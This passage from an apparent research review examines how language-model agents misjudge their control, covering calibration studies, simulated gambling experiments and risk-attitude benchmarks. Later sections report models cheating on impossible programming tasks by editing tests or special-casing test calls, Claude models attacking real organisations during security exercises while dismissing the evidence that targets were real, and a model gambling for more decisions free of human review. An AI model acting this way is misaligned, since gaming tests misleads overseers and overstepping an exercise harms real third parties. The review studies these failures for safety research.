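| Claude Opus 4.5 | Its code is correct | 61% | 27% |
| Opus | Its model beats the average | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | Its model beats the average | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | Its model beats the average | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | Its model beats the average | 54% | 8% |

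The last four rows include only runs where the agent concluded that returns were predictable. This tends to exaggerate the gap because it picks out runs where the estimate was too high, as with the agents that bid for power in the previous section. Kaddour and colleagues didn't select runs this way.

### A default of about 80%

In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then rated their own work. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 percentage points on average, often giving it about 80% even when the true score was much lower. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, but Opus 5 usually underrated its own by more than 10 points.

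Opus 5 may not estimate its own scores any more accurately than the other models do. It scored 96.8% on average, so it had almost no room to overestimate. On one task, Opus 5 and Sol both estimated their scores at about 70%, but they scored only 7% and 14.5%.

People show a similar pattern when they overestimate low control and underestimate high control, and the same explanation may apply here. An agent that starts from a guess of 80% and gives the evidence about a particular task only 16% of the weight will forecast 73% when its true success rate is 35%, as GPT-5.2-Codex did. It will rate itself at 83% when its true score is 97%. The starting guess must differ between models, though, because Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%.

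Agents can also underrate themselves. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents mostly expected tasks to take them longer than they did. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average for tasks that it finished in 17.5.

### Do forecasts improve with experience?

Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could solve half of them on average. If the model accepted a contract, it did the task and learned whether it had succeeded. On the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of its chance of success was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell somewhat.

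A forecast above 50% can be reasonable after four successes and four failures, because eight results are not much evidence. If a model starts out as confident as someone who has seen eight successes in ten attempts, those results should lower its forecast from 80% to 67% (12/18). But a model whose forecast hardly moves is learning too little from the results.

In another experiment, agents worked on 499 longer programming tasks and gave a new forecast after every tool call, such as running a command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they failed. Their forecasts therefore separated successes from failures better early on than near the end. Models that reasoned before answering did no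 better than the rest.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a task, average forecasts of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, below its actual success rate of 27%. But forecasts fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, so the agents became less confident without getting better at recognising failure.

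A model can become less overconfident without getting better at telling which of its attempts succeed. If it succeeds 35% of the time and always forecasts 35%, its forecasts are right on average but useless for deciding which work to check. When Kaddour and colleagues told the copy of the model that reviewed the code to look for bugs, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts almost equally for correct and incorrect code.

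Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for accurate forecasts at each step of a text-based game of household chores. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the agent could recognise which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so it had mainly learned which tasks were difficult.

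It is unclear whether newer models judge themselves better. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but more capable Llama and GPT models were not. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), smaller models are overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger models mainly on difficult ones. Researchers tend to test new models on harder tasks, which could hide any improvement. A fair comparison would give old and new models tasks at which they succeed equally often, as with the contracts.

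### Seeing effects that aren't there

Psychologists give people zero-contingency problems to test a different belief, namely whether an action has any effect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists showing which patients took a medicine and which recovered. In every list, patients recovered just as often without the medicine as with it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 0 out of 100.

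| Model | Average rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Knowledge of real drugs doesn't explain these ratings, because the models rated invented medicines no lower. But all the lists had a ΔP of zero, so the experiment can't show whether the ratings would have been higher for a medicine that worked. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that avoids extreme answers would also seem to find an effect in every list. The models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't prompt them to reason step by step.

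The task also doesn't measure perceived control, since the models only read about treatments that other people had chosen. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title, points out that people can play a passive or an active role in such tasks. In an active version, the model would decide who gets the medicine. If it gave the medicine to almost everyone, it would learn as little as a person who presses the button on every round.

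*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, for a related error. One task described 26 acts by members of one community, 18 of them good, and 13 by members of another, 9 of them good, so the share of good acts was the same in both. When asked to pick a teammate, people chose the community with fewer descriptions 46% of the time, compared with 15% for the models. Step-by-step reasoning removed only part of this difference.

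Mai and colleagues conclude that the models inferred a link between community and behaviour that didn't exist. But preferring the community with more descriptions can be reasonable. For someone who starts with no idea how well either community behaves, the (c + 1)/(n + 2) formula from the section on helplessness gives that community a 67.9% chance of a good act and the other 66.7%, so the first is slightly more likely to behave well. In a follow-up, the community with more descriptions had only 16 good acts out of 24, which lowers its chance to 65.4% under the formula, yet all four models tested still preferred it. This is better evidence of an error, though the error is very small.

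### Learning from one's own choices

Researchers can also infer a model's beliefs from how it learns. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early model, Claude v1.3, choose repeatedly between slot machines. They estimated its learning rate, or how far each result moved its expectations, at 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones. At these rates, an agent values a machine that pays 25% of the time as if it paid 74%.

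When the model also saw what the other machine would have paid, it learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. Lefebvre and colleagues' simulations showed that this combination can create an illusion of control. In a third version, the prompt described some plays as the model's own and others as those of "someone else". The model's learning rates for its own plays were 0.35 for good news and 0.08 for bad news, but a single rate was enough to describe how it learned from the other player's plays.

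This suggests that the model learned differently because it had made the choice. However, the prompt also excluded the other player's winnings from the total, so the difference could depend on whose winnings counted rather than on who chose. Schubert and colleagues found the same asymmetries in networks they had trained to earn as much as possible in such games, so the bias may be a good strategy there.

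*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It shows that an unbiased agent can seem to favour good news if it learns less from each new result as it gains experience. Both this agent and a biased one switch options less and less often, so a method that assumes constant learning rates can fail to distinguish them.

Newer models do tend to stick with their choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on two equally good options. The models almost always tried the same option first and stayed with it after early wins, whereas people split their choices evenly. This could be a habit that involves no belief about control. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) found another distortion in four models, which often valued a slot machine relative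 to the one beside it. A mediocre machine could therefore look good next to a bad one, no matter who had chosen it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested attachment to a choice more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked the model Gemma 3 12B for a city's latitude, then let it answer again after advice that supported its first answer, opposed it or was blank. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when they hid its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when they showed it. The effect disappeared when the answer shown came from another model. The model therefore seems to stick to an answer more when the answer is its own, but it can't have believed that its choice would change the city's latitude.

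Models also don't always learn more from good news than from bad. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that models raised their estimate of a patient's risk more when the evidence worsened than they lowered it when the evidence improved by the same amount. The models hadn't chosen anything in this task, so the result is compatible with a bias toward good news that applies only to their own choices.

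### Does a forecast measure perceived control?

Perceived control is how much difference an agent thinks its action makes. A forecast doesn't measure this, because it gives only the chance of success if the agent acts. In the venture from the first section, an agent might forecast 60% because it thinks its k is 0.5, or because it thinks the venture would succeed 60% of the time by luck alone.

This matters less in most programming tasks, because a bug rarely fixes itself. The chance of success without the agent is close to zero, so the agent's forecast of success is roughly its estimate of ΔP compared with doing nothing. An agent that is overconfident about fixing bugs therefore overestimates its control. The forecasts about investment returns are harder to interpret, because a poor model may beat the average by luck.

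Even in programming, a forecast of success doesn't show which of the agent's beliefs is wrong. The agent may overrate its skill, underrate the task's difficulty or expect failing work to pass the tests. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a copy of the model could read the existing software but hadn't seen a proposed solution. It forecast a 45% chance of success, mainly because the solution depended on an exact name that it couldn't look up. Another copy saw a plausible solution and forecast 82%, but the solution failed. More programming skill might not have helped if the agent had no way to find the name.

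A model may also be optimistic about everything, including events it can't influence. *OptimismBench* (2026) measures this by asking separately for the chance of a good outcome and the chance of its opposite. If a model gives a 70% chance that a project will finish on time and a 40% chance that it won't, the second answer implies only a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the first is 10 points more optimistic. Researchers could use such questions to estimate how much of a model's overconfidence is about itself.

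A language model's forecasts about itself may not draw on special self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in new tests. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for predictions by another model given the same record. Still, Barkan and colleagues found that models' forecasts strongly predicted which contracts they accepted, so the forecasts probably reflect something that guides their decisions.

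A cleaner test would keep the chance of success the same while varying how much it depends on the agent. Suppose an agent can send a command to a server or do nothing:

| Success if it sends the command | Success if it does nothing | ΔP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.6 |

An accurate agent would forecast 60% in every row if it had to send the command, so only its answer to the second question, about what happens if it does nothing, would show whether it knew how much control it had. To find the source of an error, the experimenter could make the agent mistype some commands in one version and have the server ignore some in another. The experimenter could also present the same record to the agent as another agent's work, with the same stakes, to test whether its own involvement changed its estimate.

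*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes two tests that come close to measuring perceived control. One removes tools an agent needs for an otherwise solvable task, and the other blocks some tasks while the agent is working on them. Both change what the agent can achieve, but they measure whether it recognises that a task has become impossible. Researchers could instead give the agent tools that work only some of the time and ask it for both probabilities before and after it tries them.

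## Do misjudgements of control change the risks language-model agents take?

Language models tend to overestimate their chances of success, and in Barkan and colleagues' experiments those estimates predicted which contracts the models accepted. But skill affects the result of a programming task, so overestimated control is hard to separate from other reasons for accepting a contract. A slot machine is a simpler test because the player cannot change the odds.

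### Letting a model choose its bet

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 per game to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a model lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet and would have done best to stop immediately. Every bet was $10 in half of the 19,200 games, while in the other half the model chose its own bets, from $5 to $100.

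| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Total wagered per game, fixed | Total wagered per game, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% | $58 | $177 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% | $51 | $483 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% | $38 | $182 |

A model that bets $10 at a time can hardly go bankrupt in a short game, which helps explain the large difference in bankruptcies. The model would have to lose its first ten bets, which happens 2.8% of the time, or play for longer. A player who never stopped would take 100 rounds on average to lose everything, but the models with fixed bets played only two to nine rounds. By contrast, a single $100 bet bankrupts the player 70% of the time.

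The total amount wagered is a fairer measure, and it was three to nine times higher when models chose their bets. They may have wagered more only because the rules allowed larger bets, so Lee and colleagues also ran games in which the fixed bet equalled the maximum allowed when models chose. Averaged over three models, having a choice still raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 percentage points when that maximum was $10 and by 45 points when it was $70.

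To find out which part of the choice mattered, they gave Llama a little more freedom in each of four versions of the game:

| Who sets the bet | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

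Letting Llama choose its bet once made it more willing to play, but it chose smaller bets, averaging $37, which made playing less dangerous. Bankruptcies became common only when it could change its bet after a loss. This suggests that choosing a bet is not enough to make the model feel in control, because if it were, a single choice should have had a large effect.

A simple explanation without any illusion is that a model that chooses its bets can keep playing a losing game for much longer. A model that loses a fixed $70 bet has $30 left and must risk all of it to play again, while a model that chooses its bets can continue by betting $5. Being able to bet less gives the model real control over how much it risks, but none over whether it wins.

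### Did the models think they could beat the machine?

Lee and colleagues looked for the illusion of control by counting phrases such as "my strategy" in the models' explanations. These phrases became more common when the prompt told a model to set itself a target. But a model told to set a target will naturally mention strategy, even if it has no illusion of control. The researchers also didn't check the counts against human judgments.

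One response from Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to a real illusion of control. It noted that the model's $5 bets had won and its $10 bets had lost, and suggested that smaller bets might help. To test whether models believe this, a researcher could ask them for the chance of winning the next round at each bet size. A model with no illusion of control should give the same answer for both.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues gives indirect evidence about what the models believed. They told some models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once would maximise expected value. Among models that chose their bets, bankruptcies fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. Gemini and Gemma had apparently not worked this out, or had not been trying to maximise their average winnings. Llama may have thought it could beat the average,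 or it may have ignored the advice.

Stating only the payout and the win rate had a less certain effect. Prompts with both facts had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of added instructions. However, the other prompts more often included instructions to set a target or maximise reward, which tended to increase gambling, so stating the odds may have made little difference.

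### Goals that make gambling sensible

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of targets in a second game, where each round offered a safe exit and three gambles. The gambles paid 9 times the stake with a probability of 10%, 3.6 times with 25%, or 1.8 times with 50%, so each lost 10% of the stake on average. Models went bankrupt in about 36% of games when told to set a target, compared with about 19% when they were not. Models with a target also chose the riskiest gamble more often.

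An agent trying to reach a target has a good reason to take large risks. Suppose it wants to turn $100 into $300 on the slot machine. If it bets everything once, it has a 30% chance. If it bets $10 at a time until it reaches the target or runs out of money, its chance is below 9%, because it makes more bets, each of which loses money on average. The large bet is the better choice for that goal, and an agent can make it without misjudging its control.

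The targets don't explain everything, because models often raised them during play. If an agent raises its target whenever it gets close, the target never gives it a reason to stop. Models raised their targets in 25% to 37% of games with the goal instruction, counting only targets they stated outright.

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) varied both the goal and the starting balance. GPT-4.1 played a slot machine for 1.1 rounds on average when the prompt gave it $10,000 and told it to preserve its wealth. When the prompt gave it $50 and told it to take calculated risks, it played for 37.4 rounds, out of a maximum of 50.

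The model's beliefs about the machines changed much less. It rated a machine that paid out half the time at 60 out of 100 for fairness, and one that paid out a constant 35% of the time at 54. A third machine became more likely to pay out after each loss, so it made some sense to keep playing after losing. The model rated it at 55, almost the same as the 35% machine. The model's behaviour therefore seems to have depended more on its instructions than on what it learned about the odds.

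### Newer models and stated odds

Lee and colleagues tested models that are old by late-2026 standards. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. Each model chose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. A model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff, and takes the sure amount when the two are equal, will switch to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.6, giving up some average reward to avoid risk, while GPT-5.6 switched at 9.5.

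GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave almost the same answers however the researchers worded the question. Opus 5 was less stable, and its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. It was also strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen more realistic scenarios, such as managing a pension fund.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they more often calculate the average payoff and act on it. Most of the older models could do the calculation, but details of the scenario led them to choose against it. The newer models aren't always risk-neutral, though. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to accepting about 8% less than the average to avoid the gamble. Sonnet 5 went from accepting 10% less to accepting 24% less.

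Other research from 2026 also finds that models differ in their attitudes to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested was risk-averse to some degree, though the sample included small models such as Gemma 2 9B. The University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* reports that models that took more risk in one of three tasks (steering a drone, choosing investments and assessing patients) also tended to take more in the others. Training with human feedback changed the models' attitudes to risk, so developers may be setting those attitudes unintentionally.

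This evidence doesn't show how models behave when they misjudge their control, because Mikaelson and colleagues told the models the odds. A model can be risk-neutral about a coin toss and still accept too many projects because it overrates its own work.

Risk aversion can protect a model from this error. The venture from the first section pays 4 against a safe 1. A risk-neutral agent takes the venture if it believes that its control k is above 0.0625, while an agent that values every gamble at four fifths of its average payoff must believe that k is above 0.14. If both agents believe that k is 0.1 but have no control, only the risk-neutral agent wrongly takes the venture. Accurate beliefs about control therefore matter more as models become more risk-neutral.

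### When honest success is impossible

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created impossible programming tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the automatic tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that checks for prime numbers to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating, however skilled it was.

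In large software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks with one altered answer and 54% of tasks with contradictory tests. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that counted how often the tests had called it so that it could give two different answers to the same question.

These models did not become passive like the dogs in the helplessness experiments, because cheating still gave them a way to pass. They also don't seem to have overestimated their chance of succeeding honestly. Writing a program that counts its calls so that it can give contradictory answers makes sense only if the model has noticed the contradiction.

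GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when they could stop and ask a person for help. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Without this option, the models had to keep submitting work after each failure, so adding it gave them real control over how the task ended. But the models could also infer from it that the task might contain errors, which could have reduced cheating by itself.

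The wording of the task also had a large effect. On smaller problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Its ability to solve the problem honestly was the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from its beliefs about what the user wanted.

Repeated failure may also encourage cheating. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38% on contradictory tests in large projects. Models may turn to cheating after honest attempts fail, but extra submissions also give them more chances to cheat successfully. The experiment doesn't show whether failure had lowered the models' estimates of their control.

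### Treating real effects as simulated

In several incidents in 2026, models underestimated their power to harm people outside the task, which is a different kind of control. Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During security exercises, Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models acted against real organisations while trying to complete the exercises.

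Suppose an action will certainly harm someone if its target is real, and will harm nobody if the target is simulated. An agent that thinks the target is real with probability q will estimate its control over that harm at q. If the target is real, the correct figure is 1, so any doubt makes the agent underestimate its control. It may then not try to avoid the harm, just as an agent that underestimates its control over something good may not try to get it.

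Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its targets were real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified only about 1% of the evidence as real. It described 72% as part of a simulation and didn't address the question for the rest.

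In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have acted as they did because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later concluded that this explanation relied too much on what the models said they believed, and that the models' reasoning favoured whatever let them continue.

One exchange shows why a stated belief may be a poor guide. Anthropic paused a copy of the transcript and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real. The model said 5%. If it regarded the harm as 100 times as bad as completing the exercise was good, it should have stopped at any probability above 1%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. In cases where the model admitted that harm was possible and was asked this kind of question, it switched to saying it was certain the environment was simulated 56% of the time, and stopped or limited its actions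 only 7% of the time.

Anthropic also edited the transcript to test whether changing the model's belief would change its behaviour. Adding signs of a real network just before the model committed to a harmful plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan completely, and in 22% of the runs with that statement, the model looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

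For Mythos 5, then, underestimating its effects was probably not the main cause of its recklessness. It may have ignored any harm that wasn't certain, or it may have shaped its beliefs to fit a plan it had already chosen. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

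Belief mattered more for an unreleased research model in another incident. The model stopped its harmful actions in every run when Anthropic inserted a statement that the environment was real into its reasoning. It stopped in 14% of runs after a neutral statement, and in none after a statement that the environment was simulated. This is direct evidence that changing what a model believes about the effects of its actions can change its behaviour. However, a model may treat a sentence in its own reasoning as a decision to follow, so the experiment may have changed more than the model's belief.

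The research model also gave up more readily when Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. With this instruction, it always stopped within four turns of discovering that its original target had shut down. Without the instruction, it seems to have continued partly because it had no acceptable way to stop, like GPT-5 in the impossible programming tasks.

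Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Clues that it lacked permission made it much less likely to continue. It misjudged what it was allowed to do, so a better estimate of its control would not have helped.

Newer models do better but still make some of these errors. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated. They were right, so this test can't measure how often they would wrongly dismiss evidence that an environment is real.

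### Does perceived control affect power-seeking in models?

None of these experiments changed a model's perceived control and then measured whether the model acquired more resources. Lee and colleagues changed how much control models really had over their bets. Anthropic changed what models believed about the effects of their actions, but measured whether the models stopped causing harm.

Mikaelson and colleagues come closest to measuring resource acquisition. In some of their gambles, the number of tokens a model won determined how much extra computing power it would supposedly receive. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 took less risk with computing power for themselves than with meaningless tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol behaved the same way with both.

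Another gamble was over how many decisions per hundred a model could make without human review. The model could accept a guaranteed number or take an even chance of 80 or 10. In one published response, Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, arguing that it shouldn't try to maximise its autonomy. GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average was 45.

GPT-5.6 Sol's choice is weak evidence that it wanted autonomy. In 93% of a sample of decisions where GPT-5.6 picked the higher average, its explanation didn't engage with the scenario at all. It might have chosen 45 over 34 whatever the numbers measured. To check, researchers could offer the same numbers for something nobody would want more of, such as hours of unnecessary delay.

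A direct test would have to change a model's perceived control without changing how often it succeeds. Researchers could do this with the server commands from the previous section. Two copies of a model would practise with commands that are followed by success 60% of the time. One copy would never see success without a command, while the other would see it 60% of the time without one. The researchers would then check that the two copies' estimates of ΔP differed.

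Both copies could then move to the same new task and spend part of their reward on permission to run a second project or on insurance against failure. If the copy that had control during practice still believes it has control, it should spend more on permission and less on insurance than the other copy. Comparing both with a third copy that had no practice would show whether having control raised demand for permission or lacking control lowered it.

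Researchers might also change a model's belief about its control by altering its internal activity. Lee and colleagues compared the internal activity of two open models when they bet boldly and when they bet cautiously. Adding the difference to a model's activity raised its bets, and removing it lowered them. Researchers could use the same method to compare a model's activity on tasks that it controls and tasks that it doesn't. But they would have to check that the change altered the model's estimates of ΔP, because it might only make the model bolder.
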